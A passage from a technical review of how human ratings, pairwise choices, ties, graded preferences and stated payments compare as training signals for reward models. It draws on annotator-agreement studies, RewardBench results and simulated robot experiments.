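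For written responses, the nearest equivalent is *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), in which crowdworkers judged replies to people with concerns about vaccines. Each worker was randomly assigned either to compare two replies or to score single replies from 1 to 5. Workers agreed on 57.3% of labels when comparing replies but only 44.2% when scoring them, partly because scores produced more ties.

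Annotators can agree more often on a simple absolute label than on a comparison. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five annotators judged AI-generated videos. They agreed 77% of the time when marking single videos as pass or fail, but 55% when comparing two videos. The gap remained after a correction for chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 and 0.35). The criteria were narrow, such as whether a body was deformed. Lian and colleagues blame the poor agreement in other projects on the middle grades of longer scales. Annotators may know that a video has failed and still be unsure whether it deserves a 3 or a 4.

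This is encouraging for labels of acceptability, which need only one dividing line. It is less encouraging for a numerical shortfall, which needs many.

Agreement can also be very high for full ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses from language models, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. But correlations are high whenever some responses are obviously much better than others. Agreement on comparisons also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts agreed much more often when they compared three systems of clearly different quality than when they compared six, several of which were similar. A high figure for ratings in one study and a low figure for choices in another are therefore very little evidence about which method is better.

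Annotators' choices between long responses are far from reliable. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts picked the same report 71.4% of the time, and they agreed more on law than on the arts.

### Why ratings and choices conflict

Ratings and choices often disagree about which response is better, though they would usually agree if they were two noisy measurements of the same thing. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for responses from Alpaca, an early open chatbot. Independently, they collected choices between two responses, with "equal" as an option. They then checked whether the response with the higher rating was also the one that annotators chose. The two labels disagreed in 59% of 500 comparisons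 by people and 58% of 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5.

Most disagreements between the two methods were mild. In 45% of the human comparisons, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The methods picked opposite winners in only 14.2%, about a third of the cases where both picked a winner.

Annotators also disagree when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others, gave half credit when only one side said "equal", and got 62.7% agreement. With the same half-credit rule, the ratings and choices in the main test agreed about 63% of the time. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the conflict between ratings and choices is ordinary disagreement between annotators.

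Some of the conflict between ratings and choices seems to come from the task. Conflicts were more common when the two responses were close in quality, and Bansal and colleagues think annotators then decide by whichever feature matters most to them at the time. In one example, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Annotators who rated them separately marked the dense one down because it was dense and didn't follow the instructions, and gave the dull one an average score because it partly followed them. In other cases, annotators rated the denser response higher but chose the more accurate one.

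A likely explanation is that people notice different things when they rate one response than when they choose between two. A response looks dull beside a livelier one, but annotators who see it alone can compare it only with the request. A rating may therefore be closer to a measure of shortfall, while a choice depends more on how the two responses differ. If so, averaging more labels would not make the two methods agree.

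The chatbots have improved since 2023, but the conflict remains. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* found that some experts' preferences matched their own scores much more closely than others' did.

### Responses that only sound better

Comparisons may also give style too much influence. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open language models judge pairs of responses, then rewrote the losing response to sound more confident, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. When the models judged again, the rewritten response won in about 35% of pairs if they compared the two directly, but in only 9% if they scored each separately.

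Scores could have been more stable simply because they distinguished less finely between responses. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score will seldom change its verdict, whether or not it has good reason to. When two responses were equally good by design, the judges gave them the same score 85–93% of the time, but called a tie only 2–7% of the time when comparing them.

Another test counts against this explanation, because it showed that the scores were sensitive enough to detect real faults. The researchers paired a response that followed three formatting instructions with one that broke some of them. Both methods usually identified the better response. When the researchers made the faulty response sound more confident, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions, but scores stayed about as accurate. However, formatting instructions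 are an unusually clear standard, and scores might be less accurate for responses to a request for advice or a story.

It is uncertain whether this applies to people. Tripathi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people also favoured assertive responses, but that does not show that comparing responses makes the bias worse. There is reason to expect the same effect, though, because people would also see the difference in tone more clearly with the responses side by side.

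There are reasons to expect a smaller difference between the two formats with human annotators than with AI judges. The people in Bansal and colleagues' study called 31% of pairs equal when comparing and gave equal ratings to 41%, so their tie rates differed much less than the AI judges' did. The responses they chose and rejected were also about the same length on average. The painting experts did slightly better with comparisons, which correctly separated paintings of high, medium and low quality 92% of the time, against 86% for ratings. A developer could test this by showing people the rewritten responses in both formats.

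### Asking the same person twice

Two annotators who disagree may both be reporting their tastes accurately, but when one annotator gives two different answers to the same question, at least one answer is a poor guide to what that person prefers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to each of their own past ChatGPT requests, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later.

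| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If each person has a stable preference and each answer matches it with probability p, then, ignoring ties, a person asked twice gives the same answer with probability p² + (1 − p)². On these assumptions, the rates in the table correspond to about 85% accuracy for "much better" and 71% for "slightly better". This somewhat supports giving strong preferences more weight in training. The researchers used only strong preferences to test their reward model.

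With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance. If all 75 answers were independent, the true gap could be anywhere from about −7 to 37 percentage points, but answers from the same person are not independent. The participants also did not score the responses, so the retest cannot show whether scores would have been more stable.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some annotations do not record a preference. They draw on decades of research on opinion surveys, where people answer questions they have never thought about because they want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. In one dataset, the same person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

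The researchers found 44 cases in that dataset where someone had rated the same response twice and given it scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 of these reflected no real preference. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, for instance about whether a neutral answer on a controversial figure was balanced or evasive. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, so they do not show how often ratings in general reflect no real preference.

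Such inconsistency can also bias results. In a second dataset, on how harmful requests are, less consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower. Removing these annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not remove a bias like this.

Ghafouri and colleagues present this as a problem for human feedback in general, but their evidence comes from ratings on a scale of 0 to 100. Someone who rates a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next may have no fixed idea of what the numbers mean, but might still choose the greeting over an insult every time. The evidence therefore casts at least as much doubt on numerical judgments of shortfall as on choices. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

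They also consider the reply that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a reward model can learn. They agree that this is often right, but point out that the 75% could instead come from the order of the responses or from surface wording, which a reward model should ignore.

### When neither option appeals

Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, found across seven studies that consumers who were free to buy nothing put off choosing when no option had a decisive advantage. Making the same options seem more similar in attractiveness also changed how often they put it off. Forcing a choice thus adds labels mainly from people who would otherwise have been undecided.

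Those extra labels can make a preference look weaker. In Gerasimou's model with a power of two, the fuller summary in the eight-point example gets 88% of the choices made when people are free to abstain. If everyone has to choose and follows the ordinary formula, it gets 73%. Bradley–Terry training would give it a lead of two units when people can abstain but only one when they must choose. Rho and Lee's model predicts no such change.

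Forcing a choice may also change which option people favour. In six studies reported in *Coping with Ambivalence*, Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar (2002) found that removing the neutral answer from a question changed the judgements people expressed, particularly about options with both very good and very bad features. A brilliant answer with one serious mistake fits that description. If an annotator would have called it equal to a bland but correct answer, forcing a choice may push the label in a consistent direction instead of a random one.

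Simonson proposes in *Choice Based on Reasons* that people who are unsure of their preferences pick the option supported by the best reasons. An annotator choosing between two useless answers may look for a reason that is easy to give, such as better formatting. However, the experiments were about consumer products, and an annotator with written guidelines has better reasons to draw on than a shopper does.

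Parker and Schrift (2011) argue in *Rejectable Choice Sets* that the presence of a no-choice option affects how people decide, even if they never select it. A "reject both" button might lead annotators to check each response against a standard before comparing them. Choices made with and without the button may then differ even on pairs that nobody rejects, so a developer should be careful about pooling the two sets.

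Forcing annotators to pick a winner removes one large source of disagreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers with ties allowed. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well. Much of the disagreement was about how small a difference counts as a tie, which forced choice avoids.

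### The time each method takes

In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, people who compared items took about a quarter to three-quarters as long as people who scored them. But they saw the items in pairs, so they may have had fewer questions to answer. In the age-estimation task, if the ten photographs formed five pairs, each choice took about 6 seconds and each estimate took about 7 seconds. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), in which eight participants judged how well captions described images, also found comparisons faster and more consistent than ratings.

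Annotators spend most of their time reading when responses are long. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators needed about seven minutes per choice, or about 116 hours for 1,000 comparisons. If an annotator who has already read both responses needs ten seconds per response to decide whether it is acceptable, adding these judgements to all 1,000 pairs takes less than six more hours. Choosing between responses is quicker than writing an ideal answer, but it saves little time compared with giving the same responses a simple absolute label.

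Annotators who spend longer on a comparison may be undecided rather than careful. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how people read two responses before choosing. Rereading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other. Those who disagreed were more likely to switch between the responses at least twice, which the researchers took as a sign of indecision. A developer could use this switching to find uncertain labels without asking annotators further questions.

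### Agreement about bad answers

Researchers seldom report how often annotators agree on pairs of bad responses specifically, so it is hard to know whether choosing between them is less reliable than usual. The nearest evidence is from *Answer Interaction in Non-factoid Question Answering Systems* (2019), in which crowdworkers rated passages that answered questions and highlighted the words that made each one good or bad. They typically rated bad answers 0, the lowest rating, and good ones 1 or 2.

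The workers agreed less about the reasons. One worker's highlights matched the other's or fell entirely within them for more than half of the good answers, but for only about 30% of the bad ones. A bad answer can have several faults, and two people may each correctly mark a different one.

If the same holds for chatbot responses, annotators could reliably report that both responses in a pair are unacceptable while disagreeing about which is less bad. One annotator might object most to an invented fact and another to a missing warning. A forced choice would then record the judgement they agree on least. A list of faults would preserve both objections, but the developer would need several annotators per response to collect them and would still have to decide which fault is worse.

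## Which feedback trains the better reward model?

To test whether the extra detail in ratings makes up for any extra noise, researchers can train some reward models on ratings and others on choices, then compare them. Few have done this, because public datasets rarely include both ratings and choices for the same responses.

### Ratings and choices for the same responses

In October 2024, Wang and colleagues published what they describe as the first comparison of ratings and choices with matched data. They collected both ratings and graded choices for the same two responses to each of about 10,000 prompts. The helpfulness ratings ran from 0 to 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful, so 4 minus the rating roughly measures how far a response fell short.

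The team trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of responses where the better one is known.

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of five qualities, including helpfulness | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Choices, all weighted equally | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then equally weighted choices | 92.7 |
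| Helpfulness ratings, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then choices inferred from the ratings | 92.9 |
| Choices weighted by strength, then helpfulness ratings | 92.2 |

Helpfulness ratings beat plain choices by 1.5 points, but by only 0.3 once the training accounted for how strong each preference was. This suggests the ratings helped mainly by showing how far apart two responses were, and that information about how good each one was on its own added little to the ranking.

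The differences are small, though. With 2,985 pairs, a score near 93 has a standard error of roughly half a point. For each row, the team also tested models saved at different points in training, with several learning rates, and reported the one that scored best on RewardBench itself. When they removed 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with the benchmark, the top score fell from 93.7 to 93.3.

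The best result came from using both kinds of label. Adding the annotators' real choices to the training of the ratings model raised its score from 93.0 to 93.7, while adding choices inferred from the ratings did not raise it. The real choices must therefore have contained information that the ratings lacked, which fits the finding that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of equally rated pairs.

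The advantage of real choices was larger when the team trained policies directly with DPO. The policy trained on real choices won 40.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 52.8% on Arena-Hard, while the policy trained on choices inferred from ratings won 32.6% and 47.7%. The starting model had scored 38.1% and 55.7%, so both policies did worse on Arena-Hard than the model did before training.

Annotators did not agree especially well at first. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raw choices scored 0.489. Filtering out stray answers and disputed pairs raised the score to 0.843, and dropping near-ties raised it to 0.878.

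The helpfulness ratings had a kappa of 0.791, but this does not show that people choose more consistently than they rate. Selecting the most similar answers is bound to increase agreement, and there were no close calls to remove from the ratings. The cleaning did help the reward model. When the team kept pairs whose answers varied widely, the top score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, and using every answer instead of the three most similar lowered it to 92.3.

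The experiment also can't show what a developer would get by paying for only one kind of label. The annotators rated both responses before choosing, so they may have chosen more carefully than people who only choose.

### What RewardBench leaves out

RewardBench only tests whether a reward model can rank two responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't measure whether the model's scores show how good each response is. Wang and colleagues' model trained on ratings usually gave scores between 0 and 4, with the same meanings as the annotators' ratings. The scores of their best model trained on choices ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response scoring −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. They therefore recommend models trained on ratings for filtering training data by a fixed threshold, and models trained on choices for reinforcement learning.

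The training data also contained little about pairs in which both responses fail completely, because the team discarded every "Neither response is valid" answer. In the guidelines' example for that option, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco. One response gives 8 p.m. and the other 10 p.m., but the correct answer is 5 a.m. the next day, or 4 a.m. in summer. An annotator forced to choose could defend picking 10 p.m. because it is two hours closer, but neither response would help someone plan a phone call.

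NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, a reward-model dataset released in 2025, has more than 40,000 comparisons by human annotators. RewardBench 2, from the same year, mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four responses instead of two, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), the best of five reward models trained on scientists' ratings of research hypotheses predicted only about 61% of held-out preferences. All three are still mainly tests of ranking, so they provide little evidence of whether a model can recognize unacceptable responses.

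### Asking what an improvement is worth

When annotators use grades such as "slightly better" and "much better", the developer has to decide how much more the second should count than the first. Whitfill and Slocum had annotators supply that number. Annotators chose the better response and entered the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the other. Some instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement with a value of 1.

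The researchers chose money because its scale has a fixed meaning: five dollars is worth five times as much as one, whereas a response rated 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1. If w is the payment, the loss for a pair is

loss = (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

Suppose the reward model scores the better response one unit higher in each of two pairs, and the annotator would pay 5 for the first improvement and 0.10 for the second. The new loss is 16 for the first pair and 0.81 for the second. Its gradient raises the better response's score in the first pair with a magnitude of 8 and lowers it in the second with a magnitude of 1.8. Bradley–Terry training would raise both scores with a magnitude of 0.269. The new loss sets a target for each score difference, so a trivial improvement can't produce a large difference just because everyone agrees about it.

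A payment records only the margin between two responses, but unlike a forced choice, it can still reflect how useless both are. In the eight-point example, someone who has no use for a summary with only two points could pay almost nothing for the fuller of the two poor ones, which would greatly reduce the comparison's influence on training.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that accurate payments for every possible pair are enough to find the developer's preferred policy. Their earlier theorem shows that choices cannot guarantee this. To test the idea, they collected more than 25,000 payments from five annotators, on responses from Chatbot Arena and from the dataset of Bai and colleagues. The annotators said naming a price took about 6–10% longer than choosing. When several of them judged the same small set of pairs, they agreed about 67% of the time.

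The annotators said what they would pay but did not actually pay it. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which the amounts people said they would pay did not differ much from what they really paid. If people overstate every payment by the same percentage, the ranking of the policies does not change. It would matter more if they exaggerated only some kinds of improvement, for instance by naming a high price for medical accuracy because it seems responsible. The annotators were also pricing answers to other people's questions, and may not have known what a correct answer was worth to the person who asked.

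One of the researchers' several checks on the payments is weak. The payments cluster more tightly around the middle than a logistic distribution would, and the researchers take this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. But that model assumes logistic noise in the choice between two given responses, and doesn't predict how margins should vary from one pair to another.

### Three tests of the payments

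In the first experiment, annotators judged two policies that differed on only three prompts. They chose the better response to each prompt, named a payment, and said which policy they preferred overall. The researchers then trained a blend of the two policies, either on the choices with DPO or on the payments with a version of DPO that uses the squared loss. They counted the result as a success if the blend gave more weight to the policy the annotator preferred.

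Payments succeeded in 90.3% of 401 cases and choices in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and payments were right in 44 of them. This is the most direct evidence that payments contain useful information that choices lack. But with three prompts, annotators could almost decide which policy they preferred by adding up their own payments. The researchers had also piloted several versions of the setup and expanded one that looked promising, which may have inflated the result.

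In the second experiment, a reward model scored pairs of responses from a public dataset in place of people. The researchers trained one policy on the exact differences between the scores and another only on which score was higher. The first policy improved 50% more than the second, as measured by the same reward model. It had also improved more after 2,000 training steps than the second had after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that payments would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many payments as choices. That is too optimistic, because people's payments would contain errors, unlike these score differences.

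The third experiment used the real payments to train a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The first five rows of the table show how often each trained policy's implied reward was higher for the preferred response in held-out pairs.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
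| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the researchers hoped, payments did better on important pairs and worse on matters of style. But on most rows neither policy did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The style figures equal six and five out of nine, so they may come from very few pairs.

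The results also changed a lot with β, the penalty for departing from the starting model. When β was 0.01 instead of 0.1, the policy trained on payments ranked 65.0% of all pairs correctly and the one trained on choices 50.0%. When β was 0.25, both got 34.0%, which is far worse than guessing. Payments did at least as well as choices at every setting, but the results vary so much that it is hard to say how big their advantage is.

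On Arena-Hard, the policy trained on payments won about 55% more often, but with 500 prompts that is roughly 30 wins instead of 19, and the difference could be chance. Both scores are also very low. Pang and colleagues report that their Llama 3 8B model won 3.9% on Arena-Hard before any preference training and 20.4% after ordinary DPO. Their model and data were different, but the contrast suggests neither of Whitfill and Slocum's policies had learned much.

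In all three experiments, the two methods differed in the loss as well as the labels. Training with the squared loss and the same payment for every pair would have separated their effects. A comparison with three or four grades of preference would also have been useful, since grades may capture much of the same information without asking anyone to name a price.

### More grades and more ties

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, treat each grade as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer response A to response B. If z is that share and d is A's lead, the loss is

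loss = −z · log σ(d) − (1 − z) · log σ(−d)

For a firm preference for A, the label z is 1 and the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. For a tie, z is 0.5. Training changes A's score in proportion to z − σ(d), where d is A's lead over B and σ(d) is the predicted share, so the comparison stops moving the score when the predicted share matches the label. If "slightly better" is labelled 0.8, this happens at a lead of 1.39.

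Suppose that 80% of people would prefer A. The table shows labels that would be correct on average under each set of options.

| Options | Labels for the pair | Average label | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 80% for A, 20% for B | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| A, B or tie | 60% for A, 40% ties | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| A, B, tie or slightly better | All "A is slightly better" | 0.8 | 0 |

The average is the same in every row, so with unlimited data all three sets of options would train the same reward model. The extra grades only reduce the noise, which lets the model learn from fewer labels. They cannot separate trivial improvements from vital ones when everyone prefers both.

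In the main experiment, a 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied the share for each pair, and the researchers drew labels at random so that they were correct on average. They trained two much smaller reward models on these labels and tested the models on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three options | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five options | 81.0% | 85.8% |
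| The exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie option. Two further grades added 0.8 points for one model and almost nothing for the other. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, each model's scores differed by no more than about half a point, so extra grades helped mainly on unfamiliar material.

The gain would probably be smaller with real annotators. The simulated ones in effect knew what share of people preferred each response, while a person knows only their own opinion. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree, but they did not test this with people.

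They also varied the share of ties in a training set of fixed size. Making a quarter of the pairs ties raised Gemma's RewardBench score from 83.2% to 84.9% and left Llama's almost unchanged. At half or three-quarters, the scores rose or fell slightly with no clear pattern, so replacing half of the clear preferences with ties did notably little damage. Models trained only on ties did no better than guessing, as one would expect, since a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score.

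*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* reports the opposite, that leaving tied pairs out of training made the reward model more accurate. Those ties came from equal ratings, not from people comparing two hypotheses and judging them equal. If scientists resemble Wang and colleagues' annotators, they would have preferred one hypothesis in many of those pairs. Labelling such pairs as ties would then train the reward model to ignore real differences.

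### Ratings against choices in simulated robots

Experiments with simulated robots have compared ratings and choices more directly, because a simulated annotator can give each method the same number of labels. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) compared the two on six tasks, including walking and standing. One reason for their study was that a choice between two bad clips cannot show that both are bad.

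Their method takes one clip from each rating level, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and penalizes the squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating. For example, if the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. Only the order of the ratings matters, so the reward model doesn't have to treat the step from "bad" to "neutral" as equal to the step from "neutral" to "good", but the reward also has no fixed zero.

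Each rating counted as one comparison, although a comparison requires watching two clips. Even so, robots trained on ratings reached higher final rewards than with any of four other methods on four of the six tasks, and learned significantly faster than with any of them on three. On the walking task, the average final reward was 737 with ratings, compared with 246 and 367 for two of the three methods that learned from comparisons.

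One of the other methods also used ratings and did badly. Kharyal and colleagues measured how closely each learned reward's ranking of behaviour matched the true reward's ranking, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

| Task | Older rating method | Three methods using choices | New rating method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.26 | 0.47 to 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Running | 0.02 | 0.81 to 0.88 | 0.60 |
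| Humanoid standing | −0.01 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.63 |

The older rating method came last on all three tasks and the new one came first on two. How a method learns from ratings evidently matters at least as much as the decision to collect them. The new method also selected clips differently and collected more of its labels early in training. When the researchers removed these features on three tasks, it did about as well on two of them.

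Early in training, when nearly everything the robot did was bad, the simulated annotator used several levels to separate bad clips from worse ones. As better clips appeared, it merged those levels into a single "low quality" level. A developer could try the same with text, asking for fine distinctions among poor responses only while the policy produces nothing better.

Eight people also rated clips, and the new method learned more from their ratings than the older one did. They found the task easy, with an average workload score of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. But nobody made comparisons in this study, so it can't show whether people's ratings would train a better reward model than their choices. People also used the rating scale very differently, with anywhere from 4 to 12 levels. The researchers avoided that problem by training a separate reward model for each person, but a developer who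 pools labels from hundreds of annotators can't do that.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of simulated feedback on ten control tasks, including driving. Besides ratings and choices, these included corrections, in which an expert replaces a stretch of poor behaviour with a better one. The reward model learned to prefer the corrected version, just as it would learn to prefer an edited response to the original. Each dataset had 10,000 items.

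With error-free labels, no kind of feedback was best on every task. Values attached to types of situation, and choices between such types, generally gave the best results, but demonstrations did best on a swimming task. The same number of items can take different amounts of effort to collect, depending on the kind of feedback and who gives it. A program can correct a robot's movements as easily as it can compare two clips, while a person may need minutes for a correction and seconds for a comparison.

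### When both responses are poor

No published experiment seems to have compared forced choices with labels that measure shortfall, at equal cost, on pairs of poor responses. Pang and colleagues trained on 2,000 such pairs but tried no other kind of label, and the two responses in each pair had equal scores. CH-Wang and colleagues came closer by having annotators both choose between responses and mark faults in them. However, their pairs were not limited to poor responses, and they used the marks to produce better responses rather than to measure how bad the originals were.

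The extra labels might not cost much. At the speeds CH-Wang and colleagues report, the budget for 1,000 choices would cover about 921 pairs with both a choice and marked faults. If payments take 6–10% longer than choices, the same budget would cover between 909 and 943 payments. In either case, the extra information would have to make up for losing less than a tenth of the pairs.

A fair test would use prompts on which the policy almost always fails, randomly assign each annotator to one kind of label, and pay for the same number of hours of each. The resulting reward models should then score responses that are much better than any in the training data, because the policy has to learn to produce such responses. Testing the models only on more pairs of poor responses would favour forced choice, which trains a model to rank such pairs. The test should also include a group that spends part of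 its budget on better responses, from a stronger model or a human writer, and makes ordinary choices between those and the poor ones. If that group's reward model did best, the main problem would be the quality of the responses rather than the kind of label.
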